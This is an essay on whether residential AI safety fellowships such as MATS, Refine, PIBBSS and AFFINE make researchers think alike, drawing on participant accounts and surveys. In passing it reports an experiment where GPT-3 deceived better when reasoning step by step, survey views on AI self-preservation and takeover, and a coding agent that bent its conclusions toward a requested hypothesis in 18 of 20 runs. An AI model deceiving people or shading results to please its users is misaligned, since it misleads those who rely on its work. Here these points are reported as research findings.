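People choose whether to write publicly about these programs, so nobody knows how typical the published accounts are. Participants may write to recommend a program they enjoyed or to warn others about a problem, while those who drifted away from the field are the least likely to write anything. The accounts are still useful for showing how influence and pressure feel to participants.

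In *Are we cooked?*, one Carnegie Mellon student recorded their views before, during and after a weekend retreat that AI safety groups at MIT and Harvard organized in March 2026. On the flight there, the student thought that companies had exaggerated the AI race with China to escape regulation and that the world wouldn't end within five years. Only one speaker at the retreat came from academia, and the rest came from companies, nonprofits and field-building groups. By the end, the student thought that there were real reasons to expect AI to automate all research very soon and that a job at OpenAI might not be inherently wrong.

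The student kept other views, still wanting full regulation of AI and still planning to go to graduate school despite more pushback than expected from people who doubted that academia would have enough impact. The student had also assumed that researchers who expected superintelligence soon would disagree with them about speaking out for regulation, but many agreed. This partial shift in views fits the Friedkin-Johnsen model, though the student also heard arguments new to them.

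Jay Bailey's experience at MATS shows how someone can defer to a mentor without changing their mind. *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research* describes a quick experiment in which Bailey and another scholar found that GPT-3, an early language model, got better at deception when it reasoned step by step. Their mentor, Owain Evans, asked them not to publish the result because he feared it would help people build more capable systems. Bailey disagreed about the danger but accepted the decision, and afterwards felt less inclined to start things independently. In Evans's defense, Bailey adds that a scholar should be able to recover from such a setback.

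The people around Bailey may have had more effect than the mentor. Many of them wanted to solve the whole alignment problem, and Bailey, a software engineer, spent a lot of time trying to get better at mathematics. In retrospect this was a mistake, since Bailey was never going to catch up with people who had competed in the Mathematical Olympiad. Bailey also left MATS to work on interpretability, having seen no convincing way for evaluations (tests of what models can do) to help. Whatever Bailey absorbed at MATS didn't prevent a later change of mind. After GPT-4 came out and governments began to take an interest, Bailey reversed that judgment about evaluations and took a job with the UK government's AI task force.

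Other scholars had different experiences because their mentors wanted different things. *Picking Mentors For Research Programmes*, by a participant in the summer 2023 cohort, explains that some mentors want engineers to carry out their experiments, some want assistants to help develop their agendas, and some want people who will come up with their own research. In *My MATS Summer 2023 experience*, an engineer in Ethan Perez's stream that summer recommends the program and describes being surprised that much of the benefit came from soft skills. That account contains no sign of pressure to agree with anyone.

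Living with a cohort can also keep people from duplicating one another's work. In early 2026, one fellow avoided two dead ends after learning over dinner that another fellow was already pursuing the same ideas, which made their choice of project more distinctive. The same fellow left with a much stronger sense that human-level AI was coming, which probably moved their beliefs closer to the rest of the cohort's.

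ARENA once made independent judgment an explicit aim. *ARENA 2.0*, by O'Rourke and McDougall, lists "Improving Inside Views" as one of the program's three goals. An inside view is a judgment that someone reaches from their own understanding of a problem, without relying on what experts think. The goals of ARENA's eighth run included integrating participants into the existing AI safety community, which could easily work against independent judgment. According to ARENA, participants rated their enjoyment of the seventh run at 9.7 out of 10 and of the eighth at 8.8, but these ratings don't show whether the course left them thinking for themselves.

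AI Safety Camp seems to have influenced some participants less strongly. One person who took part in 2021–22, commenting on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, says it influenced their decision to go deeper into AI safety, but less than MATS did. This didn't surprise them, since MATS is full-time and in person. A novelist who joined another camp finished it feeling they knew much less about alignment than they had thought at the start. If that is common, a program can make people less certain and so more open to other views, at least for a while.

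Workshops by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches techniques for clearer thinking, set out to change people more directly. CFAR designed them so that participants "could update deeply", meaning change their minds about important things. It believes this also helps people make real friends, and many participants did make lasting ones. CFAR's Anna Salamon has written that many people come out at least slightly different, not always in ways that anyone intended, and she suspects that some suffered subtle damage to their skills or outlook. CFAR held no mainline workshops between 2022 and November 2025, when it began testing a new style, according to *November 2025 Workshop Pilot Program*.

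CFAR and MIRI also ran workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), partly to recruit people for MIRI. Arthur, a participant who had applied for a MIRI internship, describes his workshop in *AIRCS Workshop*. He arrived unconvinced that AI was likely to destroy humanity, and asked staff why they put the chance at even 2 percent. They told him that progress was fast and that only a few breakthroughs remained. He thought research might easily stall before those breakthroughs, and went home with much the same opinion. One staff member told him that his questions showed he didn't really understand the risks.

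The workshop invited disagreement. Buck Shlegeris, who handled Arthur's application, gave a talk on when human-level AI might arrive and asked the audience what was wrong with his argument. Arthur thought the whole argument made no sense, but he gave a milder answer, partly because the full one "probably would not have helped my recruitment". Because his biggest problem was that he needed a job, he also found it awkward to discuss his feelings and personal problems in front of people who might decide whether to hire him.

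Shlegeris replied that Arthur had misunderstood several things, and that MIRI had turned him down because he didn't know enough about AI safety. He agreed that the situation was awkward and wished he knew how to handle it better. Salamon added that AIRCS counted it as a good outcome when someone discovered that AI safety wasn't for them, and that she tried to answer people's questions without worrying about how her answers would sway them. Both may be sincere, but Arthur still kept his strongest objection to himself, so the staff couldn't answer it and the other participants never heard it.

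## Can a program be designed to produce researchers who disagree?

Refine, a three-month program in 2022, aimed to produce researchers whose agendas differed radically from everyone else's. It failed with all five participants by its founder's measure. The founder, Adam Shimi, led a team at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, that studied how researchers should try to solve alignment.

### Doing without specialist mentors

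Shimi wrote in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) that none of the existing approaches to alignment looked sufficient to him, so he wanted many more people to work on the problem from different angles. But most newcomers learned the field from a mentor with an established approach and adopted that mentor's basic view of the problem. Shimi called MATS an "accelerated PhD" because it trained people for established agendas. Newcomers who started alone could get hardly any feedback.

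Refine therefore had a generalist mentor, Shimi himself, who would criticize ideas of any kind without assigning an agenda. The program began in France, moved to Conjecture's London office, and paid for travel and housing. Shimi wanted applicants who were, in order of priority, "relentlessly resourceful", able to draw on strange ideas, and knowledgeable about alignment. He thought it was a mistake to require a background in machine learning or mastery of mathematics.

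Before the program, participants read posts by five researchers with different views of the problem. They spent the first two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how alignment researchers reason. For the next ten weeks, they proposed ideas and discussed the assumptions and limits of each with Shimi. After each discussion, they either developed the idea or wrote it up and started on another. Shimi tried not to judge anyone during the program because he thought constant evaluation was corrosive. Five outside researchers, including Wentworth and Hubinger, agreed to assess some of the results at the end.

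The participants were Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Two already knew the field well, two had thought a lot about alignment on their own, and one was fairly new to it. The AI Alignment Forum's *Refine* page lists their posts, including Bricman's proposal for tying a model's internal representations to human ones and Chin's *I missed the crux of the alignment problem the whole time*.

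### None out of five

In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (November 2022), Shimi scored the program 0 out of 5 against its original target. Two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, but these weren't radically different from established approaches. One was still working out an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted more training before working on alignment directly.

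He still thought the participants had gained a lot. They had written about 25 posts for the AI Alignment Forum, and all five said that Refine had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Several alignment researchers told him that the participants understood the problem deeply by the end, though some participants had worked on alignment before. Other researchers were more negative. Shimi gave the praise extra weight because he thought people in the field were usually negative, but reading the reviews this way risks overrating his own program.

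Shimi's main explanation was that he hadn't pursued the target hard enough. He had advertised on websites and in chat groups for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, and rationalists, who try to improve their own reasoning. Many AI safety researchers come from these two overlapping communities. He wrote that he was never going to find a linguist or a sociologist by advertising there. None of the five participants was British or American, but Shimi thought the applicants were alike in many other ways.

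He also thought he should have selected more strictly for people who wanted to start on conceptual alignment research immediately, could cope with the strain of working independently, had their own ideas, and could learn from mistakes. Every participant needed to improve on at least one of these. But stricter selection might have made the cohort less varied, since people who are eager to start immediately have probably already absorbed many of the field's ideas.

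Shimi also regretted how he had taught. Much of his teaching consisted of feedback and discussion of two of his favorite concepts, and he wished he had begun with exercises, attacks on existing models of alignment, and a quick tour of current research. This would probably have helped participants see sooner why plans fail, but it would also have taught them the approaches that Refine wanted them to depart from. Shimi's choice of concepts shows that even a generalist mentor has commitments.

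Three months was probably too short anyway, if Wentworth was right that newcomers typically need about five years. By May 2023, Leake had founded Orthogonal, a research organization with its own main agenda, which an assessment written in November 2022 couldn't have counted. In *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change*, Leake (writing as carado, 2023) described a plan to specify a mathematical goal that would lead to a good world if an AI pursued it, and then to design an AI that pursues such goals. Whether this would have met Shimi's target is debatable, because Orthogonal's announcement says that it largely shares MIRI's model of the risk.

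Five people are also too few to show much. If each participant had a 20 percent chance of founding a radically different agenda, an excellent rate, a cohort of five would still produce none about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Even at 45 percent each, about one cohort in twenty would produce none. Refine had no comparison group, so nobody knows what these five people would have done under specialist mentors, or what the rejected applicants went on to do. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, a 2023 review of Conjecture, also judged Refine unsuccessful, but it relied on Shimi's account. The cohort shows only that removing specialist mentors doesn't reliably produce new agendas in three months.

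Shimi also came to doubt the program's goal, because training people to find new directions leaves them to work out later what would solve alignment, which is the hardest question. He thought this might be right if there were plenty of time, or if he had no ideas himself. But he believed his own team had a promising and neglected approach, and that he was worse at building the field than most people who do it. These are good reasons for Shimi to stop running Refine, but they are a weaker case for the field to stop wanting new agendas, since his approach might be wrong.

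Shimi praised MATS for taking on much of this work, but MATS had different priorities. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, a MATS report based on interviews, describes a preference for work on promising existing directions over "a profusion of speculative new agendas". In the discussion that followed, MATS said it wanted to keep supporting novel ideas but added that "we aren't Refine". It pointed out that talented newcomers who want to do theoretical work have few mentors, jobs or grants. If a program did produce researchers with radically different agendas, they might not be able to find jobs.

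### Do newcomers all start with the same idea?

Refine's design assumed that newcomers would think differently from one another if mentors gave them room, but Wentworth's experience suggests they might not. In the same 2022 post that described his training exercise, he argued against the idea of funding nearly everyone who wants to try alignment research. Supporters compared it to venture capital, where investors back many unrelated companies because they can't tell which will succeed. Wentworth objected that the newcomers' projects would be related to one another.

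Wentworth guessed that about 75 percent of newcomers from machine learning first propose some way of using AI to help align AI, such as training one model to interpret another or to find problems in another's plans. Newcomers with a more theoretical background tend to reinvent methods in which an AI infers what people want from their behavior, and his own first idea was of this kind. The 75 percent figure is his impression of the newcomers he met, who may not have been typical.

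If he is right, leaving people alone doesn't produce variety, and teaching may increase it. In the averaging models, participants arrive with different opinions and become more alike. But newcomers who arrive with the same idea have little variety to lose. Once they learn what is wrong with it, they have to look for another, and their second ideas may differ more than their first, unless they all find the same replacement. That is more likely if one teacher supplies all the objections.

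Hubinger replied that these weren't crazy or bad ideas, but "entire research topics unto themselves". Counting them as separate topics also makes newcomers look less alike. If 75 percent of newcomers have the same idea, the chance that two picked at random both have it is 56 percent (0.75²). But if that 75 percent is split evenly among three topics, such as interpreting models, criticizing plans and designing aligned systems, the chance that two newcomers share one of these topics is about 19 percent (3 × 0.25²). All three groups could still be assuming that people can trust the AI that is helping them.

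Other commenters worried that researchers were rejecting ideas too early. moridinamael thought they did so because nobody could guarantee that an idea would work, though perhaps no idea can be guaranteed to. Wentworth answered that a new domain always brings surprises, so a plan that works only without surprises will fail. Quintin Pope thought the alignment community dismissed potentially useful ideas too quickly and often for the wrong reasons, because reasoning correctly without experiments is very hard. If Pope is right, a program that trains people to abandon common ideas will lose some good ones.

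Using AI for alignment research has since become a serious plan. In 2022 the commenter David Manheim wrote that newcomers who insisted on one of the ideas Wentworth had listed wouldn't get funding without "a really great argument". In June 2026, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus, an alignment theory organization, launched the nonprofit Sequent. Its plans depend partly on whether automated research can progress fast enough. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, describes Sequent's program as a portfolio of research bets that lack resources elsewhere.

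Skeptics also take the approach seriously. AFFINE, which runs a seminar on alignment theory, expects people to leave the alignment of superintelligence to weaker AI systems by default. Its organizers say models are getting very good at well-specified problems, such as coding and technical mathematics, but doubt they will be good at finding the right questions. They add that it's hard to judge work you couldn't do yourself. So Wentworth may yet be right about the idea, but a program that had talked every newcomer out of it in 2022 would have left fewer people prepared for work now under way.

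### Recruiting from other disciplines

Wentworth's examples also suggest that people's first ideas depend on their training. If so, a program can get more varied ideas by recruiting from more disciplines, even if nobody it recruits is unusually original. PIBBSS has tried this since 2022, while generally keeping alignment researchers as mentors. Refine instead recruited from the usual places and changed the mentoring.

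The first PIBBSS fellowship, in 2022, took 20 of its 121 applicants, according to PIBBSS's report on it. About five were philosophers, four came from physics and complex systems, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, and three from biology. The rest were two economists, a chemist and a computational social scientist. Six of the 20 had almost no previous exposure to AI risk, and only four had encountered it in technical form. PIBBSS therefore reached people Refine had missed, though it attracted few political theorists, legal theorists or others from the more theoretical social sciences.

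The organizers judged that between 6 and 10 fellows made interesting progress on promising research. Theoretical projects went best, partly because philosophers and complex-systems researchers already shared many concepts with people who study idealized agents. Projects on aligning systems built with current machine learning methods were harder, and those that succeeded were mostly by fellows who already knew machine learning. Outsiders contributed most easily where they already thought somewhat like alignment researchers, which may limit how many new ideas they can bring.

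Some fellows did bring questions that a computer scientist would be unlikely to ask. PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on the 2023 fellowship describes how Matthew Lutz used his research on army ants to study what unexpected abilities might emerge in groups of language models. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed liability rules that would make AI developers pay for the risks they create, including risks too large to insure. A handful of that year's 18 fellows worked without a mentor. PIBBSS was selective about allowing this and thought it worked well, so Refine's approach may suit people who already know how to do research.

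PIBBSS has also become more residential.

| Cohort | Fellows | Time in one place | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20 | Two retreats and an optional stay in Prague | Theory made the most consistent progress |
| 2023 | 18 | Two retreats and six weeks in Prague | Mostly natural systems, few social ones |
| 2024 | 12 | Three months in London | More work on present-day machine learning |
| Winter 2026–27 | About 20 planned | About three months in Cape Town | No results yet |

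In 2024 the fellows worked at LISA, alongside other AI safety organizations. PIBBSS's report on that year says they were better integrated with the AI safety community than the previous cohort, and that PIBBSS planned to "better balance technical and theoretical diversity" in future. This could be because sharing an office made the fellows more like their neighbors, but PIBBSS had also begun to favor more concrete research, its fellows were more senior, and language models had become more important to everyone. The report also lists a need for better cohort cohesion, so the fellows may not have influenced one another much.

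For the Cape Town cohort, PIBBSS invited linguists, media scholars and others from the humanities. The location may also matter, since the fellows will have fewer chances to have lunch with the researchers who work at LISA. But an ecologist and a philosopher may both leave with their mentors' view of which risks matter. PIBBSS's reports cover fellows' disciplines, projects and careers, and don't measure whether the fellows disagree about AI.

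Experts from other fields can bring their own mistakes. A commenter on Akash's *7 traps that we think new alignment researchers often fall into* thought that people with established careers might avoid some beginners' errors but overestimate how much their "pet field" could explain. Such mistakes needn't harm the field as a whole, because averaging cancels errors best when people make different ones.

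Another commenter, replying to Wentworth's post years later, suggested pairing senior outsiders with alignment experts. Outsiders haven't picked up the experts' false beliefs or their true ones, so the two could correct each other. The commenter admitted to being a senior outsider who had trouble finding opportunities like this.

### A month without deadlines

AFFINE tries to protect unusual thinking by removing the pressure to produce anything. At its first seminar, in 2026, 30 participants spent a month together studying the hardest theoretical parts of aligning superintelligence. The organizers think most programs push newcomers toward existing agendas because they expect results within months, and the quickest way to get results is to accept somebody else's account of the problem.

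At first the participants didn't believe that nobody would judge their output, and they tried to work out what the organizers secretly wanted. The organizers responded by telling them to do ambitious theory and avoid anything empirical, or anything on which they could make significant progress in a month. This freed participants from having to publish, but the organizers were also telling them quite firmly what kind of research to value.

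AFFINE had participants teach one another so that they would depend less on any single mentor, and an app showed who could explain which topic. The organizers write approvingly that they "built a hivemind". Peer teaching spreads influence across the group, but in the averaging models a group's views narrow just as much without a mentor as with one. Participants rated the seminar's effect on their model of the alignment problem at 8.6 out of 10, which could mean that their views moved apart or that they all adopted the same new model.

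AFFINE's 19 mentors included Linsefors, who had been at Refine; Mateusz Bagiński, a 2024 PIBBSS fellow; and Kulveit, who had worried about too many people thinking like Yudkowsky. This overlap between programs gives newcomers access to people who know the less popular approaches well. It may also mean that people who depart from the mainstream increasingly do so in the same direction.

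## How much could these programs narrow alignment research as a whole?

Residential programs have trained a large share of the people who work at AI safety organizations, but they account for only a small share of the AI safety papers at the main machine learning conferences. Any estimate of how much they could narrow alignment research therefore depends partly on where one thinks the research happens.

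### How many people go through them?

MATS began running three cohorts a year in 2026. It had planned for 120 fellows in each of the winter and summer cohorts, so if those plans held, it took more than 240 people that year. The table shows which figures come from the programs themselves. It includes Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, because Anthropic runs its own fellowship and hires many of the people it trains.

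| Measure | Figure | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| MATS alumni from before 2025 who work in AI safety or security | 80% | MATS, about itself |
| Number of them at employers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute | More than 200 | MATS, about itself |
| MATS alumni from before 2025 who co-founded an active AI safety organization | 10% | MATS, about itself |
| Anthropic's first fellows who later joined it full-time | More than 40% | Anthropic, about itself |
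| People expected to finish AI safety research fellowships of all kinds in 2026 | 2,000–2,500 | Outside estimate |
| People working full-time in AI safety in 2025 | About 600 technical, 500 other | Outside estimate |

Nobody appears to have published the share of alignment researchers who are alumni, but these figures allow a rough guess. If 80 percent of the 500 or so people MATS has trained work in the field, they make up 36 percent of the 1,100 people in the outside estimate. That share is probably too high, because the estimate covers only known safety organizations and misses many people in universities. If the field is twice that size and only the 200 alumni at the listed employers count, the share is 9 percent. Alumni of other programs add to these shares. Some people attend more than one program, but only about a fifth of 647 alumni of nine fellowships had done so.

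Program alumni probably make up a much larger share of newcomers than of the field as a whole. The number of technical AI safety staff has grown by about 21 percent a year. At that rate, the field would add roughly 130 people in 2026, and MATS alone planned to take far more than that. Many alumni will end up elsewhere, but safety organizations could fill nearly all their junior research posts with residency alumni.

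The three main machine learning conferences accepted about 2,300 AI safety papers between 2019 and mid-2026. MATS led more of them than any other safety organization, but only 48, or 2 percent. Known safety organizations, programs or funders were involved in 5 of the 9 papers from 2019, but only 150 of the 954 examined from 2026. Most of the growth has come from people outside these groups. But conference papers leave out much of what alumni do. For example, the conferences accepted only nine papers on AI control, a subject that many MATS fellows work on.

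### What if every program halved its alumni's disagreements?

The formula for the judges' course can be extended to cover a program that also makes its alumni more alike:

**new variance ÷ old variance = 1 − p(1 − s²) + p(1 − p)d²**

Here *p* is the share of the field who are alumni, *s* is their standard deviation after the program as a fraction of what it was before, and *d* is the shift in their average, in standard deviations. Suppose the programs halve their alumni's spread (*s* = 0.5), as happened in each of the two imaginary houses, and leave the average where it was (*d* = 0). The standard deviation across the whole field then falls by 4 percent if a tenth of the field are alumni, 13 percent if a third are, and 31 percent if 70 percent are. If the programs also move their alumni's average by half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.5), the fall when a third of the field are alumni is 10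 percent instead of 13, because alumni now differ more from everyone else.

This estimate is pessimistic in assuming that all the programs' alumni come to hold the same view. But it also assumes that alumni don't influence anyone else, and some of them run organizations. MATS quotes Marius Hobbhahn, an alumnus who leads the safety organization Apollo Research, as saying that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without the program. A founder who learned a mistaken assumption in a residency can pass it on to a whole staff, so counting alumni probably understates the programs' influence.

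### What do alignment researchers agree about?

They mostly agree that advanced AI is dangerous. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, who rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI system better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

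| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh, so they almost certainly come from seven people. The average for the statement about turning AIs off was 1.29, which means the seven ratings added up to 9. Either five people strongly disagreed and two disagreed, or six strongly disagreed and one was neutral. Either way, the group was nearly unanimous. On statements with averages near the middle of the scale, the researchers could have disagreed sharply with each other.

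Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from one residential program, the ERA fellowship in Cambridge. This doesn't show that ERA made them agree, because someone who thinks an off switch solves the problem probably wouldn't apply.

Field also found that the least worried experts knew the fewest AI safety concepts. Only 21 percent of all respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that AI safety researchers should explain their concepts better. That may be right, but people who already worry about AI also have more reason to learn the terms.

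Once people accept that the problem matters, they disagree much more. Before a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk in February 2026, 59 attendees estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, with a median of 25 and a standard deviation of 24 points. This spread is about the same as that among the five imaginary participants before they met their mentor.

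Their timelines were closer together. They gave the year by which they saw a 50 percent chance of AI that could do more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy, and the middle half of their answers fell between 2031 and 2036. AI researchers' answers to a related question in 2023 were spread over many decades, though that question required more of the AI and was asked more than two years earlier.

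Even in this survey, the organizers may have helped create some of the agreement. Attendees mostly wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power. One critic complained that the organizers had invited people who shared an outlook, circulated memos promoting this priority, and then reported that leaders in the field supported it. An organizer replied that many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading the memos, and that some of the memos were prominent because attendees had voted for them.

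Interviews give more detail about the disagreements. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organization FAR.AI, draws on interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven expected the first human-level AI to be roughly a scaled-up language model, and four expected something quite different. Seven found it at least somewhat plausible that a misaligned AI would take over, while two explicitly rejected the idea. Others worried more about extreme inequality or the slow collapse of human institutions. They also disagreed about the field's mistakes. Some thought it was too insular or lacked independent thought, and others objected to its abstract arguments or its calls for a pause.

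The interviewer had expected less opposition to the standard views. But the sample was chosen partly for diversity of opinion, and participants were asked not to defer to others. Some may defer a good deal outside an interview. Nobody from MIRI took part, so the sample also lacked one of the field's most distinctive positions.

In 2024, alignment researchers seem to have accurately predicted how their community as a whole rated different research directions, according to AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. But they also generally thought that current agendas left much of the space of plausible approaches uncovered. By July 2026, agreement about what the community thought may have weakened. In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026) write that people they had spoken to had very different ideas of where the community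 stood, so they set up polls to find out.

### Can a field be both insular and divided?

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that AI safety researchers talk mainly to each other. Many researchers and funders live and work in the same few buildings in a few cities, and some date each other. They publish on their own forums, often without peer review. When David Krueger, an AI professor, asked researchers outside universities why they didn't submit to academic venues, a common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Transformer argues that research therefore gathers in a few clusters. Its main example is interpretability, which some academics say attracts newcomers who reinvent methods that other researchers already have.

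There is some evidence that outsiders rarely check the results of alignment research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim, though nine openly discussed their limitations. With so few papers, the true rate of independent checking could be as high as 28 percent.

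There is also a strong case that the field is divided. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists so many agendas that its compilers warn it is too long to read. People arguing about the summit survey named at least five camps that care about existential risk, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause, academic machine learning researchers and Anthropic. These camps disagree about whether anyone should build more powerful AI.

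Both descriptions can be right, because people who listen mainly to one another can still reach different conclusions. A MIRI researcher and an Anthropic researcher may argue for years about whether alignment is going well, using concepts that neither has had to defend to a sociologist. This is Kulveit's worry about imagined advisors on a larger scale. Surveys that ask for probabilities would miss this insularity, since people can give very different numbers for the same scenario.

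### Other reasons researchers might think alike

Some of the similarity among participants begins before they arrive. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) traces how the field's ideas developed and spread through four channels: career advice and web forums, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. It does not include residential programs among them. Someone who arrives at a residency after two years on the forums has already met most of the field's standard arguments, and may have rejected some of them while keeping the vocabulary.

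Admission narrows the group further. By its own count, MATS accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 percent in summer 2025. It uses the term "Connectors" for people who create new lines of research rather than carry out experiments on existing ones. Its impression is that the share of strong Connectors has fallen, although their number has probably grown with the program. This selection is a rival explanation for any apparent effect of living together, but it is also part of MATS's effect on the field.

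Money also comes from few places, which can make agendas more alike without changing anyone's beliefs. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer. Authors credited it in 120 of the conference papers, compared with ten for the next philanthropic funder. It also supports MATS, paid for Arb Research's list of agendas, and is the main funder of Transformer, which disclosed this funding while criticizing the field's closeness to its funders.

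Employers add to this. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that many organizations lacked senior people to supervise juniors, so they were extremely selective and relied heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trusted. For technical research they strongly preferred Iterators. Fellows who want a job therefore have good reason to join an established agenda and impress a well-known mentor, whether or not their program is residential.

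*Whose Safety?* (2026) classified 2,182 conference papers on safety and found that 72 percent were about interpretability, red-teaming or alignment training. Almost 94 percent relied on automated measurements, and only about 1 percent studied people. Residencies can't easily explain these patterns, because most of the recent conference papers have no known link to the organizations around residencies. Interpretability alone was the subject of 35 percent of the papers in *Whose Safety?*, while 23 percent of scholars in the winter 2024–25 MATS cohort worked on it. The categories don't match exactly, but MATS seems, if anything, to have focused less on interpretability than the conferences did.

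### Do the same AI models lead to the same research?

Researchers might also become alike by giving their work to the same few AI models. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied using the same data. They had two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each attempt it 20 times with no memory of earlier attempts.

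The agents did not all settle on one analysis. A sample of 20 human teams ran about 16 statistical models each on average, Codex ran 18 and Claude Code ran 53. To compare methods, Alizadeh and colleagues took pairs of these statistical models and calculated:

**similarity = choices that both made ÷ choices that at least one made**

The median similarity was about 0.45 for pairs of human models and for pairs from Claude Code, but 0.70 for pairs from Codex. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched the variety of the human teams. That is consistent with the number of models it ran, but its methods were clearly more uniform on this measure. The two agents also resembled each other (0.55) more than either resembled the humans (0.38 for Claude Code and 0.45 for Codex). Both agents narrowed the choice of countries, which had caused much of the disagreement among human teams.

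The agents' conclusions were easier to influence than their calculations. When asked for the results that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code supported it in 18 of 20 attempts, up from 2, though its estimates barely changed. Codex's support rose only from 3 attempts to 5. So colleagues who ask the same agent the same leading question might all get the answer they hoped for, backed by varied and respectable analyses.

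This is mildly reassuring about methods. But everyone in the experiment received the same question and data, whereas the main worry in alignment is that people will all choose the same question. Testing whether AI models make that more likely would require a different experiment.

### What would point to the residencies?

Each cause should leave a different pattern.

| Cause | When and where researchers would be alike |
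|---|---|
| Who applies and gets in | Already on the first day |
| Funders | Across programs and employers with the same funder, with changes soon after its priorities change |
| Employers | After people take jobs, with differences between employers |
| Forums and reading lists | Among regular readers, whether or not they attended a program |
| Shared AI models | Among users of the same model, mostly on work they give to it |
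| Living and working together | More on the last day than the first, with members of one cohort closer to each other than to the next cohort |

Differences between a program's spring and autumn cohorts would be especially useful evidence, because the two usually have the same funder, similar applicants and much the same reading list. If each cohort leaves with its own view, the cause is probably something that happened during the program, perhaps the influence of a persuasive mentor or a confident housemate. Comparing the cohorts on arrival would show whether they already differed.

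But residencies could also move every cohort toward the same view, and then the cohorts wouldn't differ. In that case the best evidence would come from comparing participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place, since both groups read the same forums and use the same AI models. None of the surveys described above compares cohorts with each other or with these applicants.

### Is there time for variety?

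Some people think the field should worry less about variety because time is short. Hobbhahn told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. If AI may soon become more capable than the people studying it, researchers should arguably share tools, trust colleagues they know, and concentrate on the agendas that look best. If newcomers need the five years Wentworth estimated, their new agendas may arrive too late to help.

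One reply is that a short deadline also leaves less time to discover a shared mistake. Transformer argues that the field isn't pursuing enough different approaches, given how high the stakes are. Some of the people MATS interviewed are moving toward this view, and most of the technical organizations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine execution. MATS suggests that training people to set new agendas may benefit the field more than training more people for existing ones, even though employers currently prefer people trained for existing agendas.

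Much of this dispute may come from different forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Suppose a new agenda needs four years of work and then has a 10 percent chance of success, while the same people would add 3 percentage points to an established agenda's chance. The median attendee at the 2026 summit put a 25 percent chance on AGI by 2030, which leaves the new agenda about a 75 percent chance of getting its four years. Its overall chance of success is then about 7.5 percent, so it is the better choice. Someone who sees only a 20 percent chance of having four years would put it at 2 percent and join the established agenda, even if they agreed with the median attendee about the value of variety. This calculation treats AGI as the deadline, but dangerous systems might come earlier, and AI assistance might shorten the four years.

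A field can also coordinate by having people work on different things. Under time pressure, it could divide its labor, as Kitcher recommends, by putting most people on work that might produce results within two years and a few on work that needs ten. If its members disagree about how much time they have, they may divide up in roughly this way without a plan. That would be less likely if most newcomers left their residencies with the same forecast.

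## How could a program measure its effect on beliefs, and what could it change?

A program could test whether it gives participants the same forecast by running three private surveys of them and of similar people who didn't attend.

### Three surveys and a lottery

The first survey should go out before participants get a reading list or meet their mentor, and the second in the last week of the program. A third should follow a year later, when most people no longer need a reference or an extension. Someone outside the program should hold the answers, so that participants have no reason to write what a mentor would like to read. Participants can put the same made-up code word on each survey, instead of their name, so that their answers can be linked.

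The questions should cover forecasts, threat models and agendas separately. For forecasts, participants could estimate the percentage chance of an event, such as AI outperforming the best human researchers by 2030. For threat models, they could divide 100 points among several ways things might go wrong. For agendas, they should say what they would work on if every option came with the same salary and supervision, because the program may have assigned their actual project. A program could also reuse Field's nine statements, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". Experts' ratings of these had standard deviations between 1.03 and 1.32 on a five-point scale, so a program could compare its cohort's spread on the first day to see whether the cohort was unusually uniform.

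The best comparison group would come from a lottery. If 60 applicants are good enough for 30 places, the program could draw 30 names at random and survey all 60 people on the same dates. The two groups would differ at the start only by chance, and both would see the same AI news. Manne's organizers came close to this when they admitted judges in order of application.

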